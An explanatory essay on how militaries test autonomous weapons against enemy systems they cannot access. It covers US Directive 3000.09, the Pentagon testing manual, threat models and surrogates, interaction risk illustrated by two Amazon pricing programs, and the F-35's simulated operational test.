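# Testing Autonomous Weapons Against Enemy Systems That Cannot Be Tested

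## What is the problem, and why can an opponent's system not be tested?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense directive of January 2023, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, provided they can fire without waiting for permission.

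Two weapons that attack radars illustrate the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Israeli-made Harpy can stay in the air for over two and a half hours, search a wide area and dive into an enemy radar when it finds one. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as autonomous, because the person who launches a Harpy does not choose the particular radar.

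Not everyone defines autonomy this way. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, contrasts definitions based on the degree of human control with the view of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The board defines autonomy as a division of mental work between person and computer, which can shift during a mission. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. The dispute matters less for testing than one might expect, because a weapon that waits for human approval meets the same jamming and decoys as one that does not. The two differ in how much damage they can do before someone steps in.

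### What a test looks like

Engineers distinguish between several kinds of checks on a weapon. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that a system, or a simulation, is adequate for its real use. A weapon can pass verification but fail validation if its specification leaves out something that matters in war. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and fix them during design. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission.

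On 26 May 2026 several European companies flew interceptor drones in front of NATO staff at the Sēlija range in Latvia, a clearing of two kilometres by two in a pine forest. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, describes the results. The Blaze, from the Latvian firm Origin Robotics, finds its target by radar and closes in with computer vision. In light rain it identified, approached and hit a target drone from another Latvian company, Temeso. The Kreuger 100, from Nordic Air Defense, hit on its first attempt, missed on its second and hit on its third. An interceptor from a third maker, Eraser, failed at first, and the target came back unharmed; a later attempt succeeded. (An operator decides whether to set off the Blaze's warhead, so it falls just outside the definition above, although Ruitenberg calls the drone fully autonomous.)

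If the Blaze's specification requires it to follow a small drone through light rain, the flight helped verify the system. Validation is harder. Latvia is sending the Blaze to its border with Russia, where Origin Robotics hopes it will soon bring down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. But the target at Sēlija was a Latvian-made drone flown for the test. Larger trials have the same problem. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2024, the US military sent up to 50 drones of different types at a single target, according to Breaking Defense, but the organisers still chose the drones and planned the attack.

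### The missing half

The outcome of an encounter depends on the policy of one's own weapon (A), the policy of the enemy's system (B) and the environment (*e*), so it can be written as *h*(A, B, *e*). A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes, and the agent may be a program, a crew or a mixture of the two. A military wants to know the average of *h*(A, B, *e*) over the conditions of a war. On a test range it measures *h*(A, S, *e*′), where S is the policy of a stand-in enemy and *e*′ is the weather, terrain and radio traffic of the range.

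The military has all of A and can sample part of *e* by flying at night, in the cold or in the rain, but it does not have B. More tests give a more precise estimate of the average of *h*(A, S, *e*′), but they do not reduce the difference between S and B. A thousand flights against Temeso's target would give a very good estimate of how the Blaze performs against that target, but would not show how much its performance would differ against the opponent's system.

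This is a case of distribution shift, in which the conditions a system meets in use differ from those of its training or testing. Distribution shift can happen without an enemy. Scharre recalls the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when eight aircraft lost all their onboard computers on crossing the international date line because testing had missed what the software would do there. An enemy causes such failures deliberately, by searching for the conditions under which a weapon fails and then creating them. Scharre points out that everyone who works at a nuclear power plant or on a spacecraft wants the machine to run safely, whereas a military system exists because of an adversary.

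Four separate obstacles keep B out of reach. A weapon like the Harpy, sent against a hostile radar, makes a convenient example.

The enemy's software is secret. The Harpy's designers may learn from intercepted signals what the radar's transmissions look like, but they cannot get from those signals the code that controls when the radar starts and stops transmitting.

A software update can also give the radar a new signal overnight, which makes past experience with it less useful. Leys argues that uncertainty about how rival weapons interact will not decline over time, because both sides are under pressure to field their newest systems, and lessons from how two older systems interacted may not apply to their successors.

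The enemy may react to the weapon itself. A crew that has lost radars to loitering munitions such as the Harpy will start switching its transmitter off. Even good recordings of the crew's earlier habits then no longer describe how it behaves. In the notation above, B is partly a function of A, so improving one's own weapon can change B, which is what one was trying to estimate.

The enemy may also never have shown how its system behaves in wartime, because militaries keep some radar and radio modes in reserve for war. Evidence about autonomous functions is even scarcer. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that automated modes for air and missile defence have existed for decades but have seen little use in conflicts. Even the enemy may not know how its own system will behave. Leys writes that a military cannot predict with certainty under what conditions its own autonomous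 weapons might fire the first shot.

Even if a spy delivered a complete copy of the enemy's code, only the obstacle of secrecy would be gone. The copy would begin to go out of date with the next update. Testers could learn from it how the program responds to an attack, but not how the enemy's engineers would rewrite it after their first losses, and it might lack the settings the enemy plans to load in wartime. Testers also could not test the code exhaustively. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which found that autonomy software has too many possible states, and combinations of states, to test them all.

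### The predictability dilemma

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In 2016 he argued that when nobody can supervise a weapon in real time, controlling it depends on predicting what it will do in a given environment and being able to correct it when it goes wrong. Complexity makes the weapon's behavior harder to predict, even in peacetime. Scharre draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, accidents may be unlikely on any given day but are inevitable over a long enough time.

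Competition makes the problem worse because competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither side can work out beforehand how the two systems will behave together. Scharre's civilian example is the stock market crash of May 2010, in which trading programs at least worsened a sudden fall in prices. But a system that the other side can predict is open to what he calls behavioral hacking, in which an attacker learns patterns in the system's behavior and uses them to trick it, without breaking into any computer.

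It is hard to see how rivals could make encounters between their weapons safer without making those weapons easier to defeat. If two rivals published their code, each could run the other's system against its own in simulation and look for dangerous combinations before a war. But each would also give its enemy the information needed to defeat it. Leys argues that making a weapon perfectly predictable makes it vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon. Keeping the code secret protects the weapon but leaves the encounter untested.

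Predictability is probably a bigger weakness in software than in soldiers. Scharre observes that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, whereas identical weapons share their flaws. An opponent who finds a trick that works on one weapon can try it on the whole fleet.

There are three partial solutions, each with a drawback. A weapon's owners can know how it works and keep that secret from everyone else, at least until the enemy has watched it fight a few times. Some randomness in its behaviour would make it harder for the enemy to predict, but also harder for its owners. A government could also keep the code secret and announce only a limit, for instance that its drones will not fire beyond a certain line. This seems the most promising of the three, since Leys's warning concerns *perfect* predictability and a single limit reveals far less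 than the code does.

But the other side has to believe the announcement. Scharre's account of a 1983 false alarm shows why a rival's word may not be enough. A Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were incoming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a malfunction. Soviet leaders could have asked the Pentagon over a hotline, but the Americans would have denied a launch whether or not there had been one, so the Soviets would have learned nothing from the answer.

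### Two sellers and a book about flies

We can work out the interaction in full for a harmless case from bookselling. In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology, from $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, checked the page daily and traced the price to pricing programs used by two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

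Each seller's rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to have the lowest price by a small amount, and such rules were common. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) cites a Financial Times report on software that could keep a seller's price a set amount, such as $1, below a rival's. Bordeebook's rule looks odder because it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its good customer ratings to attract an order, after which it would have had to buy a copy elsewhere and resell it at a profit.

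Each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, a rise of nearly 27 per cent a day. After *n* rounds, a starting price *p* becomes *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. The recorded prices fit this formula. Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57 soon after he began watching, and eight more rounds give roughly $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Rounding in the multipliers easily explains the difference. (The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) shortens bordeebook's multiplier to 127 per cent, which would put the peak about $88,000 too low.) On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, bordeebook's price would have taken about 51 days to return to its peak.

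Suppose each seller had first tested its program against a rival with a fixed price of $100. Profnath's program would have set a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's a price of $127.06, and neither price would have changed after that. Both programs would have passed, however long the test ran, because the growth appears only when each program's output becomes the other's input. Prices then grow exponentially if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Against a rival that always charged 0.1 per cent more than profnath, prices would have drifted slowly down. Profnath could know its own rule perfectly and still not know whether prices would rise or fall, because that also depended on the other seller's multiplier.

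Eisen also noticed the other side of Scharre's argument. Once he and his friends could forecast the prices to five significant digits, they began thinking about how to exploit that.

The military case is harder than this comparison suggests. Amazon displayed both prices to everyone, the rules stayed constant, and each round took a day, so an outsider could work out the whole mechanism and a seller could eventually step in. An upper limit in either program would also have stopped the spiral whatever the other seller did, but Eisen remarks that neither program had one. A price limit is a single number, while it is much less obvious what the equivalent would be for a weapon.

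### Failing at the task, and harm nobody intended

An encounter can go wrong because the weapon fails at its task, as when an interceptor misses or a loitering munition dives into a decoy. The opponent tries to cause such failures. Anything it does for this purpose, such as jamming, using decoys or changing tactics, is called a countermeasure.

An encounter can also do harm that neither side intended. Interaction risk is the risk of harm from how two or more systems respond to each other, even when each works as designed, as both booksellers' programs did. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" more broadly covers damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, whether caused by an interaction, a software fault or a hacker. At the extreme, Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can control it.

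Events in Latvia in the spring of 2026 show how a weapon's failure at its task and unintended harm can occur together. Ruitenberg reports that Ukrainian drones repeatedly entered the country, apparently because Russian jamming had diverted them. The drones failed at their task for Ukraine. If Russia was jamming only to protect its own territory, the incursions also harmed a third country, which neither side had intended.

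The two outcomes call for different evidence, because a count of hits and misses may not reveal unintended harm. For example, two patrol drones from rival states might each be programmed to lock their radar on to anything that comes near, and to fire if another aircraft's radar locks on to them. Both could pass every self-defence test their makers devised and still start a battle the first time they met.

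The opponent also has every reason to make the weapon fail and to hide how it will do so. But both governments would usually prefer to avoid an accidental battle, and they could avoid one more easily if each knew how the other's system responds. Each would also need that knowledge to defeat the other's system.

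## What must a military show about enemy adaptation before fielding an autonomous weapon?

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. The armed services must put each weapon through verification, validation and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, this work must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

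### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a stricter standard on paper. It said the same measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and it put no limit on what those adversaries might do. The outcome *h*(A, B, *e*) therefore had to be acceptable for every enemy policy B, which no test programme can show. The 2023 standard replaces "every B" with a set R of realistic and practicable countermeasures, and certainty with enough confidence. Testers could meet this standard, although how hard that is depends on who draws up R.

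Suppose an interceptor drone finds its targets by radar. R, the set of realistic enemy adaptations, would surely include ordinary jamming and cheap decoys. It might well omit a jamming mode that the enemy has kept in reserve and never used, because testers would have no grounds to call it realistic.

Neither version of the directive quantifies the evidence a weapon needs, though the 2023 version makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The required standard of testing rises with the harm an unintended engagement could do. A weapon for use near a crowded port should therefore need stronger evidence than one that patrols empty sea.

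The directive also does not use the new wording consistently. In its section on testing, the aim is still "to ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, and the phrase about realistic and practicable countermeasures is missing. The drafters seem to have just kept an old sentence, though a strict reader could argue that the 2012 standard survives there. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, agrees that the new text did not radically change the policy.

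The definition of failure covers any inability to perform as intended, and its listed causes include jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. A loitering munition that dives into a decoy has therefore failed even if its code ran correctly. The services must reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but they do not have to eliminate every failure.

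When the enemy is unknown, the most useful clause may be the one that limits the time and area of an engagement. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. The 2023 version added a limit on the geographic area. Testers can check these limits without knowing the opponent's software, because they depend mainly on the weapon's own clock and position. The limits are still vulnerable to countermeasures. A drone that jamming has thrown off course, like the Ukrainian drones that strayed into Latvia, may leave the permitted area while its computer calculates that it is well inside.

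### Who decides what is realistic?

The directive does not define "realistic" or "practicable", so the people who plan and approve the tests decide what those terms mean. The services run the tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans of the largest programmes.

Most fully autonomous weapons then need approval from three senior officials, all from the department seeking the weapon, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the officials verify that the tests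 have assessed the weapon under those conditions. Since 2023 they must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. They include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and, since 2023, those that defend uncrewed vehicles. The exemption makes sense because an operator can step in and the targets are objects rather than people. But a system that guards a base against a drone swarm is among the most likely to face enemy autonomous systems, at speeds that leave the operator little time to step in.

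The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text did not allow the legal review, which is part of the senior review, to be waived. The 2023 text dropped that exception, but a separate clause still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. The waiver also does not cover the duty to test.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new reviews if the countermeasures it is likely to face differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. If the enemy adapts but the weapon stays the same, the services seem to have the weaker duty of monitoring for changes that call for more testing.

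The Pentagon does not publish its reviews of autonomous weapons, so nobody outside the department can check whether the tests included the countermeasures that matter or only the ones that were easy to stage. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In 2023, another told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

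### What the testing manual adds

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), turns the directive's general standard into procedures for operational testers. It also covers live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must include both familiar cases and unfamiliar ones, which engineers call "out-of-distribution" samples. If a drone learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs, for instance, the testers might hold back pictures of the same tanks under snow or with metal cages welded over their turrets. The drop in accuracy from the summer pictures to the others estimates how badly distribution shift affects the drone.

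Testing a drone on cases it has not seen is a good defence against developers who tune a system to its test, but a weaker one against an enemy. Testers draw those cases from material they already know, such as the Pentagon's planning scenarios. The test photographs are also fixed and show only disguises that someone has already imagined, whereas a tank crew that works out which features the drone relies on will change the tank's appearance again. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment. Testers can do that for weather or terrain, but not for an enemy's wartime behaviour.

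The rules address an active opponent most clearly in live-fire testing, which must include attacks on the AI itself, such as evasion, in which an attacker deceives the model, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. The rule for simulations is less helpful. Testers validating an environment that combines real and simulated forces must focus on how faithfully it represents the American system and its surroundings. That clause omits the enemy, although other Pentagon manuals on simulation also apply.

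The manual has a larger gap in its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The Pentagon plans to extend the manual once test procedures for these methods mature. This caution is understandable, but it leaves out a method that engineers use to train agents that manoeuvre against an opponent. In a single drone, the program that recognises a tank could fall under the manual while the program that dodges an interceptor falls outside it. The directive applies to both, so testers must meet its standard for the second program without a procedure in the manual for doing so.

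In September 2025 the Pentagon added a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, but programme managers do not have to follow it. Even firmer guidance may have limited effect. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the testing clauses, so the finding does not show that anyone skipped a test against countermeasures.

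### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That slightly exaggerates the change, since the 2012 version would have expired unless the Pentagon renewed it, but yearly reviews are much more frequent.

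The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and make them robust. It sets a demanding standard for robustness, requiring a system to maintain its performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. The White House also told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, including how other countries use them. When the enemy system is unavailable for testing, this intelligence may matter more than any change to the directive, provided that it reaches the testers.

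A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could compress testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into hitting allies or civilians, because the host country could then close its bases or airspace to US forces. A test that only records whether the weapon still hits its original target under jamming would not show whether an enemy could redirect it to a new one.

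Gallego objects to what a revision might do. The memorandum itself does not order shorter tests, and the 90 days were for writing the policy. Depending on its text, a directive that officials reconsider every year could even keep up with enemy countermeasures better than one that stands for a decade.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 wording remains the best public guide to what testers must show. Plans for using the weapons are moving faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is to begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she lists cover careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but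 not testing.

Congress may settle part of the matter. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law. It would also make the operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", apparently without the 2023 qualifier about realistic and practicable countermeasures. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. It is hard to see how the office could meet the stricter standard after such a cut, especially when suitable test ranges are already scarce.

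### Britain and the legal reviews

Many countries have a separate duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its directive also requires legal reviews.

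Lawyers conducting an Article 36 review generally judge a weapon by its normal expected use, so enemy adaptation matters to them only where it affects whether an attack would be lawful. If users expect jamming and a jammed drone can't tell soldiers from civilians, the drone has a serious legal problem. Jamming that only makes the drone fall harmlessly into a field doesn't raise that problem, so a weapon can pass the review even if a competent opponent could easily defeat it.

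The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, with regular reviews of their performance limits as they learn or enter new contexts. An enemy's new countermeasure is arguably a new context, but the requirement is general and gives testers less specific guidance than the American standard does.

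### Encounters with enemy autonomous systems

Neither version of the US directive, nor Manual 5000.101, nor Article 36 specifically requires evidence about what happens when a weapon meets an enemy's autonomous system. The American texts treat the enemy as someone who takes countermeasures. A tester could read "adaptive adversary" to include a program, but nothing requires that reading.

The best opening for requiring evidence about enemy adaptation is the 2023 directive's requirement to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". In 2012 this meant behaviour that complex operational environments produce in a weapon. The 2023 version leaves out the cause, so the phrase could now cover a feedback loop between two opposing systems. In the manual, however, the Department of Defense narrows the phrase again by defining emergent behaviour as unexpected patterns that arise from components interacting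 "within a complex AI system". The booksellers' price spiral would not qualify, because it arose between two systems with different owners.

A test against countermeasures could miss the case of the two patrol drones described earlier, which set each other off with their radars, because neither side has jammed or deceived the other. The battle that follows would still count as an unintended engagement if the commanders had not meant to attack. The directive obliges the services to make such engagements rare, but it does not explicitly require the kind of test most likely to reveal this one.

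A clause to close this gap would not be difficult to write. It could require testers to fly each weapon against several autonomous opponents with different rules of response, and to record every case in which either side opened fire without an order. The results would hold only for the rules tested, but even a crude set of opponents would expose the problem with the two drones. The Senate committee's draft would instead create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the repository would track incidents, so it would provide evidence about real encounters only after they had begun.

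## How do testers build a stand-in for the enemy?

When a rule requires tests against adaptive adversaries, someone has to play them. In the United States, much of that work goes through a unit that the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) shares with the Defense Intelligence Agency. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, which covers the unit's work in fiscal 2025, describes a process that starts with intelligence and ends with a transmitter on a test range or a program in a simulator.

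The threat model, in the middle of the chain, describes what an enemy system can do and how it behaves, often in a form that a computer can run. Engineers use it to build a surrogate, the equipment or software that plays the enemy.

### From intelligence to the test range

Suppose a loitering munition like the Harpy has to find a particular mobile radar. Aircraft, ships and satellites record the radar's transmissions, and analysts add information from photographs, manuals and sometimes captured equipment. The recordings include only what the radar transmitted while someone was listening.

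Analysts then turn this evidence into a threat model. A classified document, the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, describes the threats a weapon is likely to face and guides both the tests and the design of surrogates. The analysts' uncertainty tends to get lost at this step. They may think it 60 per cent likely that the radar's crew will switch it off when a munition approaches, and 40 per cent likely that the crew will keep transmitting and rely on a decoy. If the engineers code only the more likely response, nobody who runs the model later will see that the analysts were unsure.

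The surrogate loses more realism when it is built, because engineers have to work with the equipment and money they have. For example, an earlier edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a survey of shortages, reports that the US Navy tests its torpedoes against American countermeasures, which operate differently from foreign ones.

Before a test, specialists estimate how much the surrogate differs from the system troops would meet in combat. TETRA supported 14 such efforts in fiscal 2025. But unless the Pentagon owns one of the real radars, the specialists can only compare the surrogate with intelligence about the radar, and the threat model came from the same intelligence. They can therefore catch a mistake in building the surrogate much more easily than a mistake in understanding the enemy system.

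Finally, the test team chooses among the surrogates it can get and decides how to use them. For example, a Pentagon countermeasures centre offered to imitate enemy lasers that blind the laser-ranging sensors on an autonomous Army transport vehicle. The team then reports how the vehicle performed, in a document several steps removed from the one in which the analysts first stated their doubts.

The notation *h*(A, B, *e*) helps to separate the errors. Let M be the threat model. In a fixed environment, the difference between the weapon's performance against the real enemy and against the surrogate is

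*h*(A, B, *e*) − *h*(A, S, *e*) = [*h*(A, B, *e*) − *h*(A, M, *e*)] + [*h*(A, M, *e*) − *h*(A, S, *e*)]

Testers can estimate the last bracket by running the weapon against both the model and the surrogate. If the weapon hits 88 per cent of the time against the model and 90 per cent against the surrogate, that bracket is minus two points. Testers cannot measure the bracket before it on the range, so it could be minus five points or minus sixty.

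That unknown error can also grow during development. If engineers tune the munition's search pattern against the threat model, the munition's score against M goes up, but its score against B may stay the same or fall.

### Why decisions are harder to copy than physics

The threat model is more accurate in some parts than in others. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) observes that analysts often establish an enemy weapon's physical limits much faster than the details of its sensors or decision logic. A high-fidelity model can take years to build.

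Physics also helps limit errors in estimates of an enemy system's performance. The echo a radar receives weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the maximum range at which it can detect a given aircraft grows only with the fourth root of its transmitting power. If the radar turns out to be twice as powerful as analysts thought, its range is only about 19 per cent greater than they estimated (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). Fuel, weight and airframe similarly limit how far a missile can fly and how sharply it can turn.

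Decision software has no such regularity. Suppose the radar's control program checks ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it detects jamming or whether a neighbouring radar is working, and then either keeps transmitting or shuts down. The conditions can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If analysts have seen the response to 100 of these combinations, 924 remain, and 2⁹²⁴ different programs fit the observations. Analysts can dismiss most of those programs as absurd by considering how the enemy trains and what a competent engineer would write, but the model then depends partly on their own idea of competence.

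TETRA is developing AI-driven threat models for tests of electronic warfare systems that adapt during a fight. In fiscal 2025 it looked at 38 projects in this field and produced 19 reports, some on test methods. DOT&E's public account does not explain how to check such a model against an enemy algorithm.

The Defense Science Board suggests basing a weapon's requirements on the enemy's physical limits and keeping them broad for anything likely to change quickly. The munition's designers would then prepare for any radar of roughly that size and power instead of for one shutdown routine. This is probably the best available hedge, although a munition that can wait out every plausible routine will need more fuel or better sensors. The board also wants permanent teams to keep reassessing the threat, and officials to formally decide whether to accept the risk or upgrade the weapon when the threat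 exceeds what the plan assumed.

### War reserve modes

War reserve modes, the settings that militaries hold back for war, are most useful while the enemy does not know them. A radar might have a band of frequencies that its crew never uses in exercises, or a special routine for rejecting jamming. In an autonomous weapon, the reserve mode could be a file that technicians load on the first day of fighting.

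Collecting more recordings does not solve this problem, because the enemy chose what to withhold, so the missing data are not a random sample of a radar's behaviour. If 10,000 recordings all show the radar in its peacetime mode, analysts can describe that mode precisely but learn almost nothing about its wartime mode. The extra recordings may even do harm by making analysts more confident in a model that will fail when war begins.

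A radar's antenna and transmitter limit its frequencies and power, so analysts can put bounds on modes they have never recorded. Keeping a mode hidden also means that the enemy's own crews get little practice with it. But the bounds widen as software takes over functions that once depended on fixed circuits. DOT&E warns that software-defined systems can change their operating characteristics rapidly, and it expects future enemy systems to adapt as they learn.

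Testers can give a surrogate several invented reserve modes and see whether the weapon still works. This is useful because a weapon that fails against every invented mode will probably fail against the enemy's real ones. Success is harder to interpret, because the enemy's engineers may have thought of a mode the testers didn't.

A military also risks revealing its own reserve modes to foreign satellites if it switches them on at an outdoor range. DOT&E cites security as one reason for moving some tests into simulators.

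### Physical, sensor and behavioural fidelity

A simulator can copy the enemy well in one respect and badly in another. Physical fidelity is how accurately it reproduces the way things move and what they emit or reflect. Sensor fidelity covers what each side detects, when, and with what errors, and behavioural fidelity covers what each side does with that information. Surrogates on a range can fall short in the same ways.

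The GQM-163, a supersonic target drone the US Navy uses to test ship defences, cannot fly the evasive manoeuvres or steep dives of some real anti-ship missiles.

Most radar emulators on American ranges and in laboratories reproduce only a radar's emissions, according to DOT&E, and leave out the processing behind them, including the logic that protects the radar from jamming. Engineers call these emulators open-loop because they transmit the same signal whatever the target does. A closed-loop emulator tracks the target and responds to jamming. An open-loop emulator can show whether an aircraft detects a radar, but it is a poor test of whether the aircraft can jam one.

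In outdoor trials of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, testers could not fire real missiles at the pilots, so computers simulated the missiles and a program put warnings on the cockpit displays. DOT&E (2024) reports that this program generated radar tracks even when the aircraft's radar was on standby, and that it tracked the missiles with perfect accuracy. The simulated warnings were "very probably" far better than the aircraft could produce in combat, and they gave it an advantage in some engagements. DOT&E could not measure the effect because safety rules prevented the necessary tests with live missiles.

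Testers often validate a simulator by repeating some outdoor trials in it and comparing the results. Agreement is good evidence that the simulator reproduces their own weapon and the surroundings. It is much weaker evidence about the enemy, because the surrogate on the range and the threat model in the simulator usually draw on the same intelligence. If analysts wrongly believe that an enemy crew switches its radar off when a munition approaches, both the surrogate's crew and the simulated one will do so, and the results will match even though both are wrong.

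Disagreement between the simulator and the trial would be more informative, because it would show that at least one of them is faulty. To learn about the real enemy, testers need the enemy's own equipment or evidence from combat.

### The F-35 in the Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 has a pilot, but its operational test is a well-documented case of a military relying on simulated enemies for a major decision. The test plan required 64 missions against modern threats in realistic numbers, and DOT&E explained that the outdoor ranges could not provide these threats. Only one of the ten valid outdoor trials of the F-35's defence against crewed aircraft included a fifth-generation opponent (a modern stealth fighter). DOT&E concluded that these trials could evaluate the F-35 in this role only against older aircraft.

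The Joint Simulation Environment was meant to simulate enemy systems that could not be tested directly. F-35 pilots sat in realistic cockpits inside domes that showed the view outside, while other current or former military aviators flew the enemy fighters from similar cockpits with generic controls. Computers simulated the missiles and ground defences. Threat models determined the enemy fighters' physical performance, but the aviators flying them made many of the decisions and may well have brought their own side's habits with them.

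In 2015 the F-35 programme office took work on the simulator away from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, and a government team in Maryland took over. DOT&E records repeated delays after that. The team had to combine complex hardware with many separate software models and then validate the whole simulator. By 2020 the simulator was more than three years late, and the team kept finding new deficiencies. Software licences also caused problems, though apparently only for later versions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* quotes the programme office as saying that licensing did not affect the configuration for these tests.

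Engineers used data from F-35 test flights to validate the simulator. On 1 September 2023 an executive committee accredited it "with limitations", accepting it for this particular use. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports 65 remaining deficiencies, some of them in the threat models. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged the tests would be adequate. Pilots flew the last of the 64 missions on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre.

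Testers could use flight data to check whether the simulated F-35 behaved like a real one, but the data were much less useful for checking the most advanced simulated opponents. The Pentagon had built the simulator to represent threats that its ranges lacked, so testers had few or no outdoor trials of those threats to compare with, even trials using surrogates.

The simulated missions made up 42 per cent of the required mission trials and helped to support the decision to begin full-rate production. DOT&E sent its report to the Pentagon's leaders in February 2024, and the department approved full-rate production in March. Schmidt (2024), then the director of the office, told Congress that the testing was adequate to evaluate the aircraft's overall capability in the scenarios and conditions that the test plans directed. That judgement does not establish how closely those scenarios resemble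 a war.

POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes a copy of the report that the watchdog group obtained. Censors had blacked out its overall conclusions, so the public cannot read the verdict on the aircraft. In the passages left readable, DOT&E wrote that the difficulty of the trials depended most on the capabilities, tactics and numbers of the simulated threats. Testers were less able to check these than any other input. DOT&E also found that the cruise-missile trials, which made up 22 of the 64 simulated missions, were too limited for the team to assess the F-35's performance in that role from start to finish.

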